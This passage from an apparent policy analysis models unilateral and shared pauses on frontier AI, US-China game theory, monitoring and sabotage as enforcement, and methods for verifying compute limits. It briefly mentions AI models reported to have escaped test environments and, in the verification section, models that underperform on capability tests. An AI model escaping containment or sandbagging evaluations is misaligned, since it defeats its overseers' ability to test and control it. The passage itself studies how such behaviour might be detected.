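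| Leader's rule | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Chance if the follower also finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month halt, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month halt, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Compute floors, with 5% for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
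| Lag before new models can help with research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

(Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The lag and the risk ceiling backfire when a follower keeps racing. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. With a follower, the ceiling raises the world's total chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the top of the scale, where AI is most dangerous, so the follower has time to reach that level too. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly. The ceiling's result is awkward for Lifland and colleagues, who consider a risk ceiling the ideal rule.

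The same table shows that a one-sided halt need not backfire. A 12-month halt with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. The leader restarts just as the follower catches up, then pulls ahead again because its research is much faster. In the model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds, and the halt speeds up that research. If the companies gave all their compute to customers instead, the chance would fall only to 71%, so the benefit depends heavily on how a law makes companies use the freed compute.

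The main figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from the other, for example by stopping its project. The last column of the table assumes instead that the follower's development continues to the end, in which case the 12-month halt lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

Sharing safety research could change this. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance after the halt would be 47%, even if both countries finished. That's a strong argument for publishing safety methods during a pause, although some of those methods might also help a rival build more capable models.

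All these percentages depend on assumed inputs. The 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader at full speed and the 18 months the leader would take are also judgments by the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and that the follower's government doesn't change course in response to a pause. If the United States halted, the Chinese government might spend far more to take advantage of it, or might slow down because it felt less threatened.

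The ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages, but it could change too. The risk ceiling does badly partly because Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the top half of the scale. If more of the danger came early, slowing down late would expose the world to less of it. The model shows that a rule can make American AI safer and the world more dangerous, but it doesn't show that any actual bill would do this.

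### What export controls and better security add

In the model, the United States can lengthen its lead by slowing the follower's own research or by making copying harder. Export controls on chips mainly slow the follower's research, while better security against theft and limits on training AI on another company's outputs reduce copying.

| Change to the follower | Time to catch a halted leader | Chance of catastrophe after the longest safe halt |
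|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth in research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Copying halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

A 10% cut to either copying or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. Copying may look like the better target in the table because the cuts listed there differ in size. Gan doesn't cover what each measure would cost or whether it is feasible. Halving copying would be very hard, because much of it relies on published papers and on models that anyone can pay to use.

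Chip controls also take effect slowly, since China would keep the chips it already has. Controls in force for years before a pause would therefore help more than new ones imposed on the day it began. This gives advocates of a one-sided pause a reason to support export controls even if they dislike the rivalry behind them. Better protection against theft also takes time to build, so Anthropic's decision to use its delay for this could make a later national pause safer.

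According to Zvi, Amodei supports three bills on chip controls. He argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI before democracies do. That is a reasonable objection to a long American halt, but under the follower model it is much weaker against a halt of a few months.

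### Would the work move into secret military programmes?

Even if China did nothing, a ban on private work might move frontier AI into the American military. A participant in the forum exchange about pausing AI thought governments would probably manage to stop only private companies, and military AI would then become the frontier within about three years. Any further pause would then need a treaty against secret military research, which the participant thought impossible.

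The US military could certainly afford to train a frontier model. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per Nvidia H100, the 100,000 chips for a training run would cost roughly $3 billion, and the Pentagon spends well over $100 billion a year on research and development. A pause would also leave private companies with idle training chips and engineers looking for work, unless the law provided for both. Many of those engineers might refuse to work on secret weapons, but a programme wouldn't need all of them. The three-year figure is a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

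The government would also have to want such a programme. A president who supported a pause because he feared losing control of AI would have little reason to continue in secret, but one forced to accept it by Congress might have plenty, especially if he thought China was still going ahead. The danger of displacement is therefore greatest if Congress passes a one-sided ban over the president's objections and exempts the armed forces.

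Someone else in the exchange said they would welcome AI research going underground, because each discovery builds on earlier ones and small teams that can't publish, sell products or raise money would progress far more slowly than today's open industry. This seems right for illegal private groups but less so for a military programme with thousands of staff and a large budget. Even that programme would lack the customer income that helps pay for new data centres, and it would hear about fewer outside discoveries. Greater secrecy would also leave China with less to copy.

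Secrecy would also make the danger worse in other ways. Private companies have publicly reported that several AI models escaped their test environments, but a secret programme might tell nobody. Outside researchers couldn't test the models, and military developers would want systems that are good at attack. Foreign governments would probably assume the worst about work they couldn't see.

The nearest precedent is the 1963 test ban, which moved nuclear testing underground without slowing weapons development. But the military already ran those tests, whereas an AI ban would take the work away from companies that are now ahead of the military. The ban would therefore probably cause some delay, even if the government started its own programme. It would backfire if the loss of outside scrutiny outweighed the benefit of the extra time, and nobody has good evidence on whether it would.

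Legislators can reduce the danger by applying the ban to government agencies and their contractors, and by requiring inspections of idle training chips. Courts could enforce the ban more easily against a contractor than against a classified programme, so Congress would have to rely heavily on its intelligence committees and its control of the budget.

Critics also expect the least cautious engineers to move to countries without a pause. Countries other than the United States and China have only about 18% of the world's AI compute, so engineers who left for one of them would have far fewer chips, at least until its government bought more. Washington could limit those purchases through export controls, but it would have much less influence over engineers who went to China.

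## Would rival countries keep to a shared pause?

A shared pause answers the main objection to stopping alone, because it leaves no major rival free to pull ahead. In the follower model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe is 29% after a 12-month American halt and only slightly lower, at 27%, if both countries halt for 12 months. But the two countries could halt together for 24 months, while a lone American halt would have to end after 12. The longer halt lowers the chance of catastrophe whether or not the first country to finish can stop the other, to 7% if it can and 79% if it can't.

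Each government would have to keep its promise to pause while believing that breaking it might bring enormous power. Whether a government would keep its promise depends on what it expects to gain by continuing development while the others pause.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a shorter sentence for betraying the other. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. If the AI race works like this, each country will race even when it is certain that the other has stopped.

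In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by going after the stag if he expects the other to help, and by taking a hare if he expects the other to leave. Neither wants to abandon a partner who stays, so they will cooperate if they trust each other enough.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, because a country that races alone can still destroy itself. To the chances of extinction in his toy model, 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, he adds 10% if neither rushes. A country's best choice also depends on how much it values the world that survives. Suppose it gives a value of 1 to a world order that it leads, 0.2 to one that its rival leads, 0.6 to a mixed order and 0 to extinction. These four values are invented. Multiplying each by the chance of survival,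 and giving each country an even chance of winning if both race, produces this table:

| Value to the country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Country races | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The country does slightly better by holding back than by racing if its rival holds back, but much better by racing if its rival races. If the rival sees its own position the same way, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to.

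The country gains only 0.04 by holding back if its rival keeps its word, and loses 0.21 if its rival doesn't. It would have to be at least 84% sure that its rival will keep its word before holding back made sense. So even in a stag hunt, two governments that both want to stop may need inspectors before either will.

If the value of the mixed order falls below about 0.56, a country does better by racing alone than by sharing a pause, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the value rises to 0.8, the country needs to be only 49% sure that its rival will keep to the pause. Persuading each government that it could live comfortably with the other might therefore help a pause as much as persuading it that AI is dangerous.

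Two countries racing could also be deadlier than one, because each might lose control separately. If the chance of extinction with both racing were above about 87%, a country with these values would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Few governments seem to think the danger is near that high.

Carlsmith also warns that predictions of betrayal can be self-fulfilling. If American officials keep saying that China will never pause, Chinese officials have less reason to expect the United States to pause.

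#### If one government thinks the danger is small

The game is no longer a stag hunt if a government doesn't believe the warnings. Suppose the leading country thinks superintelligence carries a 5% chance of extinction whoever builds it, and 1% if neither side rushes. With the same values as before, it would value racing alone at 0.95 and a shared pause at 0.59. If it also expects a 60% chance of winning an open race, it would value that race at 0.65, more than the pause, so it would refuse to pause even if both sides were certain to comply.

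A trailing country with the same beliefs might sign, though it would still prefer to cheat if it could get away with it. If it thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, an open race is worth 0.42 to it, compared with 0.59 for a shared pause. A rival's signature is therefore weak evidence that it fears the technology, and American critics are right that a country can want arms control simply because it is behind.

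### How inspections could deter a cheat

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan goes on to study an agreement between the leader and the follower. He assumes a prisoner's dilemma, which makes cooperation harder than in Carlsmith's example. The game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance. More monitoring uncovers a hidden project sooner, on average.
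3. Each government decides whether to pause or to advance in secret, without seeing what the other has decided.
4. If monitors discover a secret advance in time, the other country chooses between restarting its own programme and continuing to wait. If it restarts, the cheat is back in an ordinary race.

Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. He calculates these scores from inputs he chose, including a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both do. He also assumes that each country values full control four times as much as surviving with no control.

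A country that cheats gives up a guaranteed 2.5 points for a chance at 3.2, but gets only 1.0 if its secret project is discovered in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%. At the start of the pause, monitors have 12 months to find the project before the follower catches up. A discovery rate of about 3.2% a month would be enough to deter cheating, even though the average secret project would then take 31 months to find.

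This helps treaty negotiators, because inspectors don't have to be nearly perfect. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Leaders who believe a single successful breakout would end their country may not accept monitoring that is only good enough to deter a rational rival.

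### Why the response window shrinks

The response window is the time a country has to act between the start of a rival's secret advance and the point when that advance becomes decisive. In Gan's model, the window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that began two years into the pause would have 16 times as much compute as one that began on the first day and would do research four times as fast, even though both would start from the same AI models.

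| Months into the pause | Response window | Discovery rate needed each month | Can both countries afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | No |

Each country gains 1.5 points by cooperating, so it will give up at most 1.5 points for monitoring. Under the assumed tradeoff between points and monitoring, that allows a discovery rate of up to about 5.6% a month, which is enough to deter cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window falls below that length in month 18.9.

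A treaty's drafters could easily miss that the deadline for finding secret projects would have to get shorter as the pause went on. Suppose they require monitors to find any secret project within a year. That would be adequate on the first day of the pause, but a project that started in month 12 could overtake the leader in 8.6 months, before monitors were required to find it.

The terms of the agreement change the date considerably:

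| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

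Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and will spend more on monitoring. The figure for cheaper monitoring does not mark a point at which the pause would fail. In the example of a 36-month pause, a country that began cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to overtake the leader before the pause ended.

In this model, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. That is a strong argument for limiting both chip production and training during a pause, although better training methods could still shorten the window.

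#### Could a five-year pause last?

Plan A's pause would have to hold for five years, from 2035 to 2040. A rough extension of Gan's equations gives about three years of cooperation if monitoring cost half as much, and about three and a half if the countries also matched their safety research. By the fifth year, a secret project would need only about one month to catch up.

These figures are probably too pessimistic about Plan A. They are based on compute growing about a thousandfold in five years, which the electricity supply may not allow. Plan A's pause would also begin when AI is far more capable than at the start of Gan's game. But the basic problem would remain, because Plan A lets chip production continue. Its supporters need to explain how inspections would become much faster or cheaper over the five years, or consider an earlier restart.

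#### What the months depend on

Gan says that the values he gives to survival and control aren't based on evidence, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end in month 12.4.

Some of his assumptions make cooperation look easier than it would be. In his model, monitors never raise a false alarm, and the cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Even with an affordable treaty in force, both countries may race if each expects the other to. On the other hand, the model leaves out that governments could renew an agreement repeatedly, which would give each of them more to lose by cheating.

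He also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, even if it stays paused for the full 36 months. In that case, a follower that cared only about who finished first would have no reason to cheat.

The threat to restart is the weakest part of the game. It can enforce the agreement only if a race is dangerous enough that both sides want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to rejoin it. Gan also tries the much higher risks from his follower model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovers cheating would then rather keep waiting than race, and because the follower knows this, the threat isn't believable until after 6.1 months of safety research. The agreement then holds only until month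 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat works from the start, but the benefit of avoiding a race is so small that cooperation ends almost immediately.

### What would bring China in?

A pause that froze today's models would keep China behind the United States for as long as the pause lasted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States threaten to throttle China through trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal.

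Gan's game supports the claim about second place. In its main example, each country would get half the control over the future if they raced, and cooperation ends in month 18.9. If the leader would get 55%, the follower has less to gain from avoiding a race, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9. If the follower would get 55%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7.

Letting China catch up first would create a different problem, because when countries have equally capable AI, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. If a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's agreement holds until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement can't start. Negotiators would therefore do better to offer China a larger share of the benefits than more chips. For example, they could guarantee it access to approved models and an equal say in when the pause ends.

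Trade restrictions would make an open race less attractive to China. In the stag-hunt example, a country would value an open race at 0.25 if it had a 40% chance of winning and at 0.16 if it had a 20% chance, both well below the 0.54 for a shared pause. Once China had signed, though, the restrictions would discourage cheating only if they slowed a secret project, which limits on chips would do but tariffs mostly wouldn't.

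The threat also works only if the United States would lift the restrictions in return for a pause and keep them otherwise. Many supporters of chip controls want to keep them whatever China does. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If China expects to get the chips anyway, it has less reason to agree to a pause in return for them.

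China can also retaliate. When the United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both sides then suspended these measures. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres, and CNA reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

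American leverage may fade as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to develop their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought the companies were probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States has time to use its leverage, but each restriction gives China another reason to replace American chips.

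### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

Two days after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development" of AI. He was speaking generally about proposals from American executives, and Washington had offered no deal for him to reject.

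Guo was warmer about talks between governments. Two weeks later he said China was willing to keep up exchanges with the United States through the new AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). He added that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. A two-country pause would fit badly with that position, and the Trump administration is unlikely to accept the UN in that role.

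Prominent Chinese scientists discussed the American proposals at a forum in Hong Kong. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, quotes Gao Wen saying that "development is paramount". Gao directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

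Gao did make an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he said restrictions should target. These systems are close to what advocates of a pause fear most, and Amodei's latest essay proposes a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. A shared rule on self-improving AI may therefore have a better chance in Beijing than a pause on all frontier models. However, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The rule would therefore need a wide safety margin, which would extend it to more systems.

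None of these scientists speaks for Xi Jinping, and public statements before a negotiation are partly bargaining. The scientists' statements show that China's leading experts take some of the dangers seriously, but give no sign that China would stop if the United States did.

### The US-China dialogue since September

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported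 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

In November, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet again, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quoted him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting them to share best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Common tests and warnings about incidents could help prepare for a pause, because a treaty would need both countries to agree on what counts as dangerous. But Bessent didn't mention limits on training.

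After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. The governments did not put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

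The dialogue may have stalled. Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and it calls the status of the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Chinese officials see an internal fight in the United States and don't know whom they can talk to.

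Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chinese officials would also have to consider whether the United States would keep its word. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a later president could abandon an agreement that the Senate never ratified. Salib's concern about permanent second place therefore also applies to a pause meant to be temporary, since China would depend on a future American government to end it fairly.

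The American Conservative's *Marking Time in U.S.-China Relations* points out that a system for reporting incidents is neither enforceable nor verifiable. No one can enforce a hotline either, but the United States and the Soviet Union still found theirs worth having. The incident channel could build some of the confidence that the stag hunt requires. For example, if a Chinese laboratory reported an escaped model before American intelligence discovered it, Washington would have some evidence that Beijing tells the truth when it doesn't have to.

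### Sabotage as enforcement

If restarting the race is too dangerous to be a believable threat, a country could threaten to wreck the secret project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such threats already restrain the great powers. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country that sought AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage its training runs, first by hacking and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. Carlsmith mentions that countries could even agree to build data centres that are vulnerable to attack, in case cooperation breaks down.

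Sabotaging a rival's project has an advantage over restarting one's own, because it removes a dangerous project instead of adding another. It also needs no treaty. Frontier training takes very large buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, so the targets are hard to hide. But a country that expected sabotage would put its chips underground or spread them out, which would also make inspections harder.

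The most worrying feature is that a frightened government might accept a high risk of war. In the stag-hunt example, a country that discovers its rival racing can join the race, which is worth 0.29. Suppose sabotage would either restore the shared pause, worth 0.54, or lead to a war, counted as 0. Sabotage would then look better than racing if the chance of war was below 46%. If the country couldn't join the race and could only wait, which is worth 0.08, it would accept a chance of war of up to 85%.

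The sabotage might also hit a rival that had kept its promise. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and intelligence agencies detect 80% of real projects but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the country complies. Then about seven in ten alarms would be false. Late in a pause, when a real project could catch up within months, leaders would have very little time to find out whether an alarm was real.

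Governments have come close to preventive attacks of this kind before. In 1963, the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but he wasn't interested. In 1964, shortly before China's first test, President Johnson's advisers decided against attacking alone. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Neither country attacked, and China's bomb proved tolerable to both. Leaders who thought a rival was about to gain permanent control of the future might be more willing to attack.

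After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger secret nuclear programme. Israel didn't have to fear a nuclear reply, but the United States and China would if either bombed the other, because both have nuclear weapons. Hacking would be less likely than bombing to start a war between them, though it may achieve less. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

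The danger of a preventive attack exists even without a pause. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were a year away from a decisive superintelligence, they would have a reason to attack those companies' data centres, or the Taiwanese factories that make the chips. A shared pause removes that reason while each side believes the other is complying. If one side suspects cheating, the reason returns, and the suspicion may be harder to tolerate because the other government gave its word.

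A treaty could lower this risk by setting out milder steps to take first. For instance, inspectors might have the right to enter a suspicious building within days. If a country refused, members could cut off its supply of new chips before anyone considered sabotage or restarting development. Each step takes time, so these procedures would have to be fastest towards the end of the pause, when there is the least time to respond.

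## Can limits on AI be checked?

Inspectors with access to a data centre can count its chips within days, but working out what the chips are calculating takes much longer. Inspectors also can't count chips in a building they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the problem in roughly this way and finds that the unknown buildings are the weak point.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the methods that inspectors could use. They assumed a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret project and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors. They still think countries could probably check many kinds of agreement, including one signed very soon. But most of the methods need years of development, so an early agreement would depend on giving inspectors physical access, which removes the need for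 chips that can report their own location.

### Counting chips and finding buildings

Limits on new chips are the easiest to check. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a registered data centre. They could later return to count a random sample, and leave cameras to show whether any chips were removed. Sampling makes the count quick. If 200 of a hall's 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors who checked 150 positions at random would have a 95% chance of noticing.

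American officials could practise some of these checks now, because export controls already require them to find out where chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement would need. It rates remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and audits of how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer as novel. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, are not listed as signatories.

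Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, in a search limited to large facilities.

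Satellites can help find the largest data centres, which have unusual cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records narrow the search, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is actively hiding it, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

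How hard a limit is to check depends on how high it is. Proposed bans on training start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. By a rough calculation, 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest of these limits in three days and the highest in eight years. Governments could therefore do much of the checking for a cap of 10^27 by satellite, but that cap would allow a training run almost three times as large as Grok 3's. For a cap of 10^24, they would have to account for nearly every chip. Krueger claims that they could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips, but that would still leave up to 20,000 missing. If those were all H100s in one place, they could reach 10^24 operations in a day and a half.

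Scher and Thiergart therefore put more trust in tracking chips than in searching for secret data centres. They also want governments to get information from people who know about a secret project, since an engineer may reveal one that satellite images would not show. A whistleblower programme could offer asylum, and inspectors could interview engineers in neutral places. Both could start within a year.

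Together, these methods can deter cheating even if none is excellent by itself. In the game from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 32% chance of timely discovery was enough to deter a country from cheating at the start of a pause. Three independent methods with a 12% chance each would together reach that level. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, since a state that keeps its engineers quiet is probably also careful to hide its buildings.

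### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. The surest way is to switch the chips off, which would also stop permitted uses. Other methods let the permitted work continue but give less certainty.

One way to check limits on AI is to have the operator record every job its chips do. Inspectors then pick some of the jobs and rerun parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the records are probably accurate. If the records also account for nearly all the hours the chips were available, too few hours remain for a large unrecorded training run. But inspectors need the code to repeat a job, and a frontier developer's code may be among its country's most sensitive secrets. There is not yet a data centre that both the United States and China would trust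 with it.

Another method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, far more than they need to answer questions in text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a finished model, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a new one together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if governments need something soon, because it uses existing equipment and inspectors never have to see any code. It would interfere with some legitimate work, such as generating video, and might stop working if developers changed how they train models.

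Measuring a chip's power use from outside is even less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this alone would work against a government trying to deceive inspectors. The method would be more reliable if inspectors saw the code once, recorded how much power the approved job used, and then watched for changes.

Hardware could eventually do more of the checking. One design puts a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or block it from joining a large group. Both countries would have to be sure that the other hadn't built a secret weakness into the processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on any processor that both sides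 trust. The recording gives inspectors raw evidence of what the cluster did, but it can't help with undeclared clusters.

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to develop:

| Method | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Who has which chips | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | Declared chips are still there | Under 1 year |
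| Satellite images | Large new sites | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Secret projects | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored entrances to data centres | Chips aren't leaving | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | What each chip is doing | 1–2 years, plus a year to install |
| Proof that a tested model is the one in use | Nobody swapped the model | 1–4 years |
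| Chips that report their own location | Chips haven't moved | 2–4 years |
| Security built into new AI chips | What each chip is doing | 3–5 years |

These estimates, from November 2024, describe how long the work takes once somebody makes it a priority, so the time remaining has not necessarily fallen by two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* agrees that inspectors could visit data centres today, but notes that visits take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits and tests designed to expose active deception, isn't feasible yet.

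An agreement could instead limit what models are able to do, and have inspectors test them. Proving that the tested model is the one in use looks like a solvable engineering problem. The tests are less reliable, because a developer could train a model to underperform on them, or a capable model might underperform without being trained to. Scher and Thiergart warn that this may be impossible to rule out for sufficiently advanced AI. They also doubt that their methods in general would work on superintelligent systems, which is a reason to start checking before such systems exist.

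### Why research is harder to check

Restrictions on research are harder to check than a cap on training, because research leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. His draft agreement allows 16 unmonitored chips, on which a researcher could make many discoveries of this kind.

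Two things make limits on AI easier to check. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would have to test ideas on bigger, more visible clusters. Few people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could concentrate on them.

Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research or make them easier to check. To detect secret projects, he relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could copy this. It could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The other country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power, so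 nobody knows how well it would work between rivals.

For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated review. A program would read a company's code and experiment records and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. Full-time auditors could also work inside the companies, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

His most useful idea may be to check for the results of forbidden research. A secret team with a few chips might discover a better training method, but would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors review every large training run for methods that weren't known before the agreement, the team can't use its discovery on any monitored cluster. The team could still make the discovery, but it would be much less useful without a large secret data centre.

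Scher concedes that secret data centres remain the hardest problem and that several of the paper's 28 measures, such as telling researchers what the rules are, don't verify anything. The list includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening employees. Scher also leaves open which research a treaty should forbid, and that choice would determine how hard the treaty would be to check. He warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Software that watches everything a researcher does at work would be dangerous if run by a government that already monitors its critics, and a treaty with China would require one such government to run part of the system.

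Automating AI research would make limits harder to check, and AI companies are trying to get their models to do most of it. Today, a secret project needs experts, who may talk, resign or move abroad. Once AI can do the work, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. This is a good argument for restricting research early, if governments are going to restrict it at all.

### How quickly better methods undo a limit

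Suppose a pause freezes the frontier, but a hidden project keeps working with a fraction *f* of the compute that went into the best existing model. If better methods cut the compute needed for that model by a factor of *g* each year, the project can match it after this many years:

ln(1/f) / ln(g)

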